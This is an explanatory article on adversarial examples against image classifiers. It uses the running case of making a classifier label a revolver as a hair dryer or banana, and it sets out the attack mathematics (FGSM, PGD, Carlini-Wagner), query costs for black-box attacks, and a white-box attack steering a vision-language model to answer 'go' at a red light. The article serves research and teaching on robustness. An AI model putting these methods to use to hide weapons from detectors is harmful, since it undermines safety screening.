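# Adversarial examples that make an image classifier take a gun for a harmless object

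## What an adversarial example is

In 2023, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini broke AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers, using attack code he had GPT-4 write. He found that a classifier with the defence was no more robust than one without it (Carlini, 2023). Press reports on the work said that an attacker could make such a classifier mistake a gun for a banana or an apple.

An image classifier is a model that assigns a whole picture one or more labels from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gives a wrong answer, although a person would still label it correctly. Pictures are the best-known case, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also mention malware scanners, spam filters, ad-blockers and voice assistants as targets in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

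### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255, so a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high becomes 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these through many layers of arithmetic, using weights set during training, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each label on its list. Many classifiers in the research literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose labels include "revolver" and "hair dryer".

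A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the logit for label i, its probability is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The classifier returns the label with the highest probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a revolver produces a logit of 9 for "revolver", 6 for "hair dryer", and logits too low to matter for every other label. Softmax gives "revolver" about 95% and "hair dryer" about 5%. If someone alters the photograph so that the logits become 6.5 and 8.5, the classifier returns "hair dryer" at 88%. That figure expresses only the gap between the two logits, although it looks like confidence. The attacker only had to get another label's logit above the one for "revolver".

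Some services return the confidence vector, which is the full list of scores, one per label. This list matters a good deal to an attacker who cannot look inside the model.

### The perturbation and its budget

The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered picture and the original picture x, so the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. In the usual formal definition, which Carlini and colleagues set out, the altered picture is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from x is at most some small ε. Papers differ on whether the model must also classify x correctly.

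The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the most that any single pixel value may change. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so budgets appear as fractions. With ε = 8/255, each red, green or blue value may change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 150,528 values may change at once, each independently up or down.

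The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it restricts the total change but lets the attacker distribute that change unevenly. If every value in the picture above changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is about 12.2. With an ℓ2 limit of that size, an attacker could instead turn 49 black pixels white and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

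Both rules assume that a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. They are convenient because anyone can check them, but they fit many real situations badly. For example, someone carrying a gun past a camera cannot set every pixel of the image, as someone uploading a photograph to a website can. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues on such grounds that security is a weak justification for the small-perturbation rule, and that most of this work would be better presented as research on machine learning itself. Carlini and colleagues concede that the rule is "highly limited", but defend it on the grounds that a model that fails under tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though a model that withstands them may still fail under other conditions.

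### The first demonstrations

Evasion attacks began with spam and malware. Spammers misspelled tell-tale words and added innocent ones. Early mathematical work dealt mainly with linear classifiers and other simple kinds. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) described a method that also worked on non-linear classifiers. The method follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the classifier's score fastest.

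Their practical case was malicious PDF files. Removing material from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attack only added keywords, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a file past a linear classifier. They also illustrated the attack with an image of a handwritten "3", which they altered until the classifier labelled it "7". In the plain version of the attack, the altered digit looked only faintly like a 7. Another version added a term that pulled the image towards genuine sevens, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. A person probably would not still read that mixture as a 3, so only the plain version is a clear adversarial example in the sense used here.

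Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and brought the problem to photographs. For each picture, they chose a wrong label and searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 length that made the network return that label, while keeping every pixel value within its permitted range. When they applied this to AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, it labelled altered pictures of quite different things "ostrich", although it had labelled all the originals correctly. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and the paper magnified the differences tenfold to make them visible.

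Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Crafted perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The damage evidently depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that simple linear classifiers also have this problem, which many readers had taken for a defect of deep networks. Theorists are still working out how general it is; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt.

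### Which wrong label

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, as with the ostriches. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, calls these "error-generic" and "error-specific" evasion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes targeted attacks as strictly harder for the attacker. Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, because the defender must rule out every wrong label.

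For guns, it matters a great deal which wrong label an attack produces. An untargeted attack that changes a picture's label from "revolver" to "rifle" counts as a complete success in the statistics, but a system that raises an alarm at any weapon label would still raise it. Changing the label to "banana" would prevent the alarm. Carlini and colleagues point to a similar asymmetry in malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign.

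An attacker who wants to hide a gun succeeds if the classifier gives it any label outside the set of weapons. Neither of the standard measures counts exactly these errors. Untargeted success rates are too high to the extent that they include confusions between one weapon and another. Success rates for a single chosen label, such as "banana", are probably too low, because a label like "umbrella" would hide the gun just as well.

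### What the attacker has to work with

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or works from a different model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses "grey-box" for the cases in between, such as when an attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

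Black-box access varies in how much a service returns for each picture. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters by attacking Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target labels and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, just under 13 of the 255 steps. The services in the table are their examples of each kind of access as of 2018, but all the results come from Inception v3.

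| What the attacker has | Example | Targeted success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any model with published weights | not part of this test | none needed |
| Full confidence vector | Clarifai's detector of unsafe images | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top few scores (in the test, only the top label and its score) | Google Cloud Vision | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Labels only (in the test, only the top label) | Google Photos | 90% | 2.7 million |
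| No access | A system the attacker cannot query | not part of this test | none possible |

The label-only figure comes from 100 images, and the other two come from 1,000 each. At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with the full confidence vector and about $6,500 with labels alone. Withholding the scores also made the attack somewhat less reliable, but did not stop it. An attacker with no access to the target model has to build the adversarial example on another model and hope that it also fools the target.

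Researchers who test defences usually assume that the attacker has the system's weights, though few real attackers do. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something easily replaced, like a key. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the particular defence works. Researchers developed existing attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may defeat those attacks only because nobody has yet adapted them to it.

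### How researchers count success

Attack success rate is the share of attempted pictures on which the attack reaches its stated goal. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, counts only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly beforehand, so the classifier's ordinary mistakes do not count as successes. Its strictest definition of success also limits the number of queries and the size of the perturbation. A success rate means little without those limits. For example, the paper cites two attacks on Inception v3 with reported untargeted success rates of 92.2% and 100%, and one cannot tell from these numbers alone which attack is stronger.

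Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under a specified attack and budget. If a classifier labels 78% of unaltered pictures correctly and an untargeted attack succeeds on 90% of those, its robust accuracy is 7.8%.

In a targeted attack, the attacker's success rate can be lower than the classifier's error rate, because the classifier may give a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) tested a defence for ImageNet classifiers with targeted attacks at ε = 16/255. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 98.6% of cases, the correct label in 0.6%, and another wrong label in the remaining 0.8%. A low targeted success rate therefore doesn't show that a classifier is labelling images correctly.

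Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit, because a stronger attack may find more pictures that the classifier gets wrong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) partly addresses this by running four attacks on each picture and counting it as a failure for the classifier if any of them succeeds. On more than 50 models from 35 published defences, this almost always gave a better estimate than the defence's original evaluation, even though the attacks were not adapted to any particular defence.

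### What does not count

Classifiers make many mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, Inception v3's top label is correct for 78.0% of ImageNet test pictures, so it gets more than one in five unaltered photographs wrong. A gun labeled as a hair dryer may be one of these ordinary errors, which Vassilev and colleagues exclude from the field. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find adversarial examples because it doesn't search for failures as an attacker does. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

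Poisoning the training data, unlike using an adversarial example, is an attack on the model itself. Someone who controls part of the training data can teach a model to give a preset label to any picture containing a certain pattern, called a backdoor trigger. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels, which anyone can then add to a picture to get the preset label. The attacker has to interfere both during training and when presenting the picture. An adversarial example needs only the second step, so it works even on a model whose training data nobody tampered with.

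Replacing the gun with another object does not make an adversarial example. If an editor paints a banana over the revolver and the classifier returns "banana", the classifier is right. Carlini and colleagues exclude changes large enough to alter what the picture means. A picture said to show a gun "seen as" fruit is therefore an adversarial example only if a person looking at the altered picture still sees the gun.

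### Detectors and vision-language models

A plain image classifier labels the whole picture with one entry from its list, and it fails when that label is wrong. If the list has no entry for guns, the classifier mislabels every photograph of a gun, even without an attacker.

An object detector finds objects in a picture and gives each a box, a label and a score. Operators normally discard boxes whose score falls below some threshold, so an attacker can hide a gun by pushing its score below that threshold. The gun then disappears from the output, with no wrong label for anyone to notice. A detector can also draw the box correctly but mislabel the object, or report an object where there is none.

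A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in text, so its errors are not limited to a fixed list of labels. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this with a white-box attack on PaliGemma 2, an openly available model. The model was given a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. After four optimisation steps, the logit for "stop" was still higher than the logit for "go", at 13.1 against 11.8. By the twentieth step, "stop" had fallen to 5.6 and "go" was at 13.7. In this test the model behaved like a classifier with two labels, but the same procedure works for any word in its vocabulary. When NVIDIA optimised the picture for "eject" instead, the model answered "eject".

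## Why a small change can flip the label

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It looks the same as the original to a person, but GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled it "gibbon". The alteration moved each pixel value either up or down by 0.007 on the classifier's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

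Researchers still disagree about why such a small change can flip the label. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier.

### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier computes a logit for each class by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the classes are "revolver" and "hair dryer", and let wᵢ be the "revolver" weight for pixel value xᵢ minus the "hair dryer" weight. The "revolver" logit then exceeds the "hair dryer" logit by Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, plus a constant that does not depend on the picture. Adding a perturbation δ to the picture changes this difference by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ.

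An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ independently between −ε and +ε. Each term of the sum depends only on its own δᵢ, so the attacker lowers the lead the most by subtracting ε wherever wᵢ is positive and adding ε wherever it is negative. Each term then lowers the lead by ε|wᵢ|, for a total reduction of ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|. If the picture has n values and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the total reduction is εmn, which grows with n even though no value changes by more than ε.

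In a constructed example with weights chosen for easy arithmetic, the picture again has 150,528 values and ε is 2/255. Every weight difference between "revolver" and "hair dryer" is 0.01 in size, half of them positive and half negative. The attacker can then move the lead by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. If "revolver" led by 8 before the attack, "hair dryer" now leads by about 3.8, and softmax over the two labels gives "hair dryer" about 98%.

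Random noise of the same size barely changes the lead. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 2/255, the contributions mostly cancel, and the lead typically moves by 0.01 × 2/255 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The attacker's perturbation moves the lead 388 times as far, although it changes each pixel value by the same amount.

The photograph had a lead of only 8, although with these weights, and ignoring the constant, the lead could in principle range from about −753 to +753. A real photograph uses the whole range of pixel values but matches the weights poorly, so most of its contributions cancel too. The perturbation uses less than 1% of that range, but it matches the weights perfectly, so none of its contributions cancel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calls this a sort of "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint signal that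 matches its weights and not to much stronger ones that don't.

### How far the linear account goes

Neural networks are nonlinear, but designers build them largely from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges of input, because such networks are easier to train. Near a given picture, the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels can therefore be used in place of a linear model's weights. The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

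The paper reports tests on handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, which leaves the digits legible. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. After that network was trained on randomly perturbed digits, its error rate on adversarial examples was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples with their correct labels, lowered the rate to 17.9%. The linear account predicts this difference, since random changes cancel and give the network little to learn from.

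A further comparison used a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. So a less linear model can be less confident when it is wrong. However, these networks generalise poorly, and attempts in the paper to train deeper ones that resisted attack ended in high error on the training data.

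*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. A network made of piecewise-linear parts divides the space of possible pictures into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. Instead, the line between them crossed many regions, significantly more than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

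That conclusion is probably too strong. A hillside made of many small facets can still slope steadily downwards, and the argument only needs the slope to keep roughly the same direction over a distance of ε, which the number of facets does not measure. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raises the more serious objection that classifiers with less linear behaviour have not turned out to be more robust.

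This account explains how a faint pattern spread over 150,528 values can flip a label when the weights respond to that pattern, but not why training produces such weights.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a classifier gives weight to faint patterns in photographs because they help it predict the right label, on new photographs as well as on the training set. Training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier learns these patterns along with features that people recognize, such as ears and tails. An attacker can erase or replace the faint patterns without changing anything a person would notice.

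"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" considers a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker chooses, for each picture, the permitted perturbation δ that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test, because small perturbations can make it disagree with the label.

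To test whether adversarial perturbations really contain such features, the researchers trained a new classifier only on pictures that looked mislabelled. For each picture, they chose a target label, perturbed the picture until an ordinary classifier gave it that label, and then recorded the target as the correct label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog, with nothing visible to justify the label. They then tested the new classifier on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

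The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad animal classes. The change to each image could have an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger ImageNet pictures.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
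| Perturbed, each filed under a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, each class filed under one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% and about 11%. The last row, where each class gets a fixed wrong label, is the strongest evidence. With random labels, a little of what people see may leak into the perturbation and help the new classifier, as a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found. With fixed wrong labels, the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer, so a classifier that relied on it would score close to zero on the real test. The new classifier still got 43.7% and 64.4% right, so it must have learned something true about cats and dogs from perturbations that look like noise.

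They also ran the experiment in reverse. They used an adversarially trained classifier to build a set of pictures that kept, as far as possible, only the features that classifier used. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 48.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.25% and 4.49% for ordinary training on the original pictures. Changing only the data had made the classifier more robust, although adversarial training reached a much higher robust accuracy of 82.48%.

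### How real the features are

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that such patterns should be called useful, because a meaningless backdoor trigger also helps a classifier predict a label. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help under other ways of learning, and they tried three that do not use labels: matching different views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They measured accuracy as a share of what the same method achieved with the original pictures.

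On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, pictures containing only non-robust features kept 64.5% of the accuracy under ordinary training with labels, 14.1% when the network learned by removing noise, and 7.4% when it learned by matching views. Pictures containing robust features kept 88.0%, 86.1% and 77.5% respectively. Non-robust features therefore look more like shortcuts for one kind of training than general facts about the objects. This weakens the claim that they are as good as any other feature, but it does little to reassure someone deploying a gun classifier trained on labelled photographs, because the shortcuts work in that setting.

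Another objection is that some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network and no other, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing that carries over to real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say that non-robust features need not be the only cause.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an ordinary attack relies on real patterns in the data and how much on flaws in one network's weights, which it calls adversarial bugs. The test uses four more copies of the attacked network, trained from different random starting weights. A perturbation that changes a real pattern should also shift the copies' outputs, since they learned from the same pictures. If only the attacked network reacts, the perturbation has exploited a bug. The score compares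 the shift in the copies' outputs with the normal difference between genuine pictures of the two classes. It is near 0 for a bug and near 1 when the copies respond as they would to a real change of class.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, weak attacks relied on bugs in a sizeable share of cases. Once the perturbation budget passed a certain threshold, most of the successful attacks changed features of the data. Adversarial training raised that threshold to about 32/255 and protected well against bugs.

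The two kinds also differ in how well they survive small changes to the picture. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial pictures with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts that they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Pictures built not to fool the other copies kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to their true label. Slight cropping may therefore be enough to undo a bug.

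The method assumes that copies trained from different starting points end up using the same features. Crawford and colleagues say that this assumption may fail for some networks and datasets, and that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds. The method is still the most direct test of the feature account so far, and the result supports that account for all but the smallest budgets.

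### Distances in high dimensions

In the geometric account, each picture is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Distances in that space behave in ways that are hard to visualize.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 wrong. By the isoperimetric inequality, an error region of that size keeps the other points as far away as possible when it is a round cap. For large n, the edge of this cap in n dimensions lies about 2.33/√n from the equator. Half of the sphere lies on the cap's side of the equator, so at least half of all points are within roughly that distance of an error. In 150,528 dimensions, that distance is 0.006, whereas two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

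*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses a version of the theorem for random noise. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies made by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value in a photograph. The noise has an ℓ2 length of about 39. The theorem implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of a copy that the classifier gets wrong. The errors under noise are therefore enough to explain this short distance, without any special weakness in the classifier.

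*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the reasoning to classes of any shape, and to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If a class takes up enough of the space, nearly every point in it is close to the boundary with another class. But photographs of revolvers are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and it is not at all clear that they meet this condition.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studied the question with an artificial task in which the right answer is always known. The data are points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to say which sphere a point comes from. A boundary halfway between them would resist every perturbation shorter than 0.15, but standard networks have great difficulty learning such a robust boundary when the number of dimensions is large. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018)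 later computed features that give a near-perfect classifier on the same data, even under attack.

High dimension makes each remaining error more harmful, because so many correctly classified pictures lie near it, but it does not make adversarial examples inevitable for every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that fundamental limits may exist but cannot fully explain adversarial examples, since people can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard photographs. When attacks could change each CIFAR-10 picture by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5, their adversarially trained network labelled 70.9% of the pictures correctly, while an ordinary network labelled none correctly.

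Geometry explains one result that the feature account cannot. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that various convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, at any fixed depth and any layer width. These networks have not been trained, so they cannot have learned predictive patterns from photographs, and some of the vulnerability must come from the design of the network.

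### Too little training data

Even if a robust classifier exists, training it may take more examples than anyone has. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple model of data, a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while learning a robust one can require a number that grows with the square root of the dimension. For a picture with 150,528 values, the square root is about 388, but this only indicates the scale because the number of examples also depends on the model's constants.

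The gap does not depend on the training method or the type of classifier, because the data lacks the necessary information. Schmidt and colleagues also found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets, and they suggest that it explains part of the difficulty of training robust classifiers. The proof does not justify a stronger claim about photographs, which are much messier than the simplified distribution it covers.

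The experiment with mislabelled pictures counts against a stronger version of this account, in which adversarial examples are only a symptom of too little information. If that were true, another classifier should not be able to learn to recognise real cats and dogs from the perturbations. The weaker version fits the feature account well, because a classifier that must ignore non-robust features has less information to use in each picture and so should need more pictures.

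### Features that share directions

Each layer of a network turns the picture into a list of numbers called activations. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature such as "fur" or "metal barrel" as a direction in the space of these numbers. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Storing more features than that is called superposition. Some of the directions must then overlap, so activating one feature also slightly activates others, which is called interference.

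Interference does little harm in ordinary pictures because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose the direction for "metal barrel" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other features. Pushing each of those features by 0.1 raises the "metal barrel" reading by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1.0, without changing the barrel itself. Reversing the signs would lower the reading for a barrel that is in the picture. The sum has the same form as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels.

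*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that in very small networks, vulnerability to adversarial attack closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. The paper treats it as uncertain whether this result extends to real classifiers, whose vulnerability has other good explanations.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often features appeared in the training data, since networks store more features when those features are rarer. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, although vulnerability dipped markedly where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

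Gorton and Lewis have indirect evidence from a real classifier, the ImageNet network ResNet18. They examined versions of it using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a short list of features. Activations were easier to rewrite in versions with more adversarial training, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last layer they examined from 126 to 351. They acknowledge that nobody can yet adjust superposition in a full-sized network and measure the effect on robustness. They regard superposition as at least one cause of adversarial examples and take seriously the idea that it is the main one.

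In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which the true class of an input can still be computed after any perturbation, so they could tell a real change of class from an error. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between its learned directions. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each limit on perturbation size produced no adversarial example.

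Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer represented CIFAR-10's ten classes in only two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how a perturbation would affect the scores for other labels, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". When the layer had ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on those classifiers, so overlap between the classes in the final layer cannot have been the main reason there. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

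### Which accounts can be true together

Most of these explanations answer different questions, and the evidence does not require choosing among them. The linear account describes the way many small changes add up to a large one. Non-robust features explain why training makes a classifier sensitive to patterns that people overlook, and superposition describes one way a network might store those patterns. A shortage of data would make the problem harder to fix, and in high dimensions any remaining errors lie close to ordinary pictures.

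Researchers disagree about the main cause. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* named linearity as the primary one, while Ilyas and colleagues called vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well. Both claims now look too sweeping, because untrained networks can also be fooled and some adversarial examples fool only a single set of weights.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it depends on the data and on how much the attacker is allowed to change the image. Stevinson and colleagues think it depends on how the network stores the feature. The same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and brittle in one that does not. An experiment that held the data fixed and changed only how a full-sized classifier stores its features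 could settle this, but nobody yet has the tools to run it.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two views using a small network. He made 100 artificial features, 30 strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at every setting he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at two of the settings. The adversarially trained network had less superposition because it had fewer features to store.

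The set-up nearly guarantees this close match. The weak features never exceeded 0.2 in size, while the attack budget was a tenth of the average length of the input, or roughly 0.9 or more. An attacker could change any weak feature by several times its size, so keeping one would have helped the network little. The experiment shows that the two accounts can describe the same event, but as Elimadi himself says, whether they do so in a classifier of photographs remains open.

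### Whether the same perturbations sway people

If adversarial perturbations contain real patterns from the data, they might slightly affect human vision too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They made perturbations using models whose workings they knew, matched the models' first stage of processing to that of the human eye and brain, and briefly showed people the altered pictures. Perturbations that fooled many different vision models also influenced the labels these people chose.

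In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) again found that these changes influence people. In one of their examples, a slight perturbation makes a network confidently label an elephant "clock". The effect on people's choices is much weaker than the effect on the network. A viewer who is forced to choose may lean slightly towards one answer and still see an elephant.

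Other researchers asked whether people can guess what a machine will answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* suggests that they often can. Its tests included pictures in which the attack had altered only 2% of the pixels, near the border, and made a network mistake a daisy for a jaguar. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between pictures. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the experimenters controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

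That result is a good reason to distrust experiments in which people pick the machine's label from a short list. It weakens the finding of Elsayed and colleagues less, because they measured whether a perturbation changed people's own answers. They also chose perturbations that work across many models, which are the ones most likely to contain real patterns from the data, by the test of Crawford and colleagues. If the feature account is right, we should expect a small effect on hurried viewers. None of these experiments suggests that a person with time to look at a perturbed photograph of a revolver would take it for a hair dryer.

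## Attacks with full access to the model, and the failure of defensive distillation

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can work out how each label's logit responds to each pixel value, and use this to calculate a perturbation that will work rather than guess one. Nearly all white-box attacks solve the same problem and differ mainly in how they search for the solution.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the problem for a targeted attack as follows. C(x) is the label that the classifier gives to picture x, t is the label that the attacker wants, and D is a measure of distance:

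minimise D(x, x + δ) such that C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

The condition C(x + δ) = t is hard to work with because the label either changes or doesn't, so the attacker can't tell how close a failed attempt came. Attackers replace the condition with a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the classifier gets closer to choosing t. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log Fₜ(x), where Fₜ is the softmax probability of label t. If t is "hair dryer", the loss is 3.0 when the label's probability is 5% and 0.13 when it is 88%.

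Some attacks find the smallest perturbation δ that produces the target label t. Szegedy and colleagues did this by minimising c‖δ‖² + lossₜ(x + δ) for different values of the constant c. Other attacks limit the size of the perturbation to ε and reduce the loss as much as possible within that limit.

### Steps along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), mentioned earlier, uses the whole budget in one step:

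x′ = x − ε · sign(∇lossₜ(x))

The gradient ∇lossₜ(x) has one number per pixel value, which is negative where raising that value would lower the loss. In the untargeted version, the attacker uses the loss for the correct label and adds the step instead of subtracting it, which makes the correct label less likely.

This is fast but crude, because the gradient only describes the network close to the original picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

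xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇lossₜ(xₖ)))

The "clip" operation keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 1 by moving any value outside those limits to the nearest permitted one. PGD usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image.

Suppose the picture shows a revolver, the target is "hair dryer", the budget is 8 of the 255 steps and α is 2. Here is what the first PGD step might do to three of the picture's 150,528 values:

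| Original value | Allowed range | Random start | Gradient of the loss | After a step of 2 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112–128 | 127 | negative | 129 | 128 |
| 64 | 56–72 | 60 | positive | 58 | 58 |
| 254 | 246–255 | 254 | negative | 256 | 255 |

If the logits are 9 for "revolver" and 6 for "hair dryer", the revolver's lead is 3. The random start barely affects this lead, because random changes cancel. Suppose the lead has an average gradient of 0.001 per pixel value, on the 0-to-1 scale. Without clipping, the step would lower the lead by 150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255, or 1.18. Clipping slightly weakens the step, so the lead falls to about 1.9, and the probability of "hair dryer" rises from 5% to 13%. If the gradient kept the same size and direction, "hair dryer" would take the lead on the fourth step.

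### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest perturbation that works and were willing to spend more computing time on it. Their attack replaces the cross-entropy loss with a function of the logits Z:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

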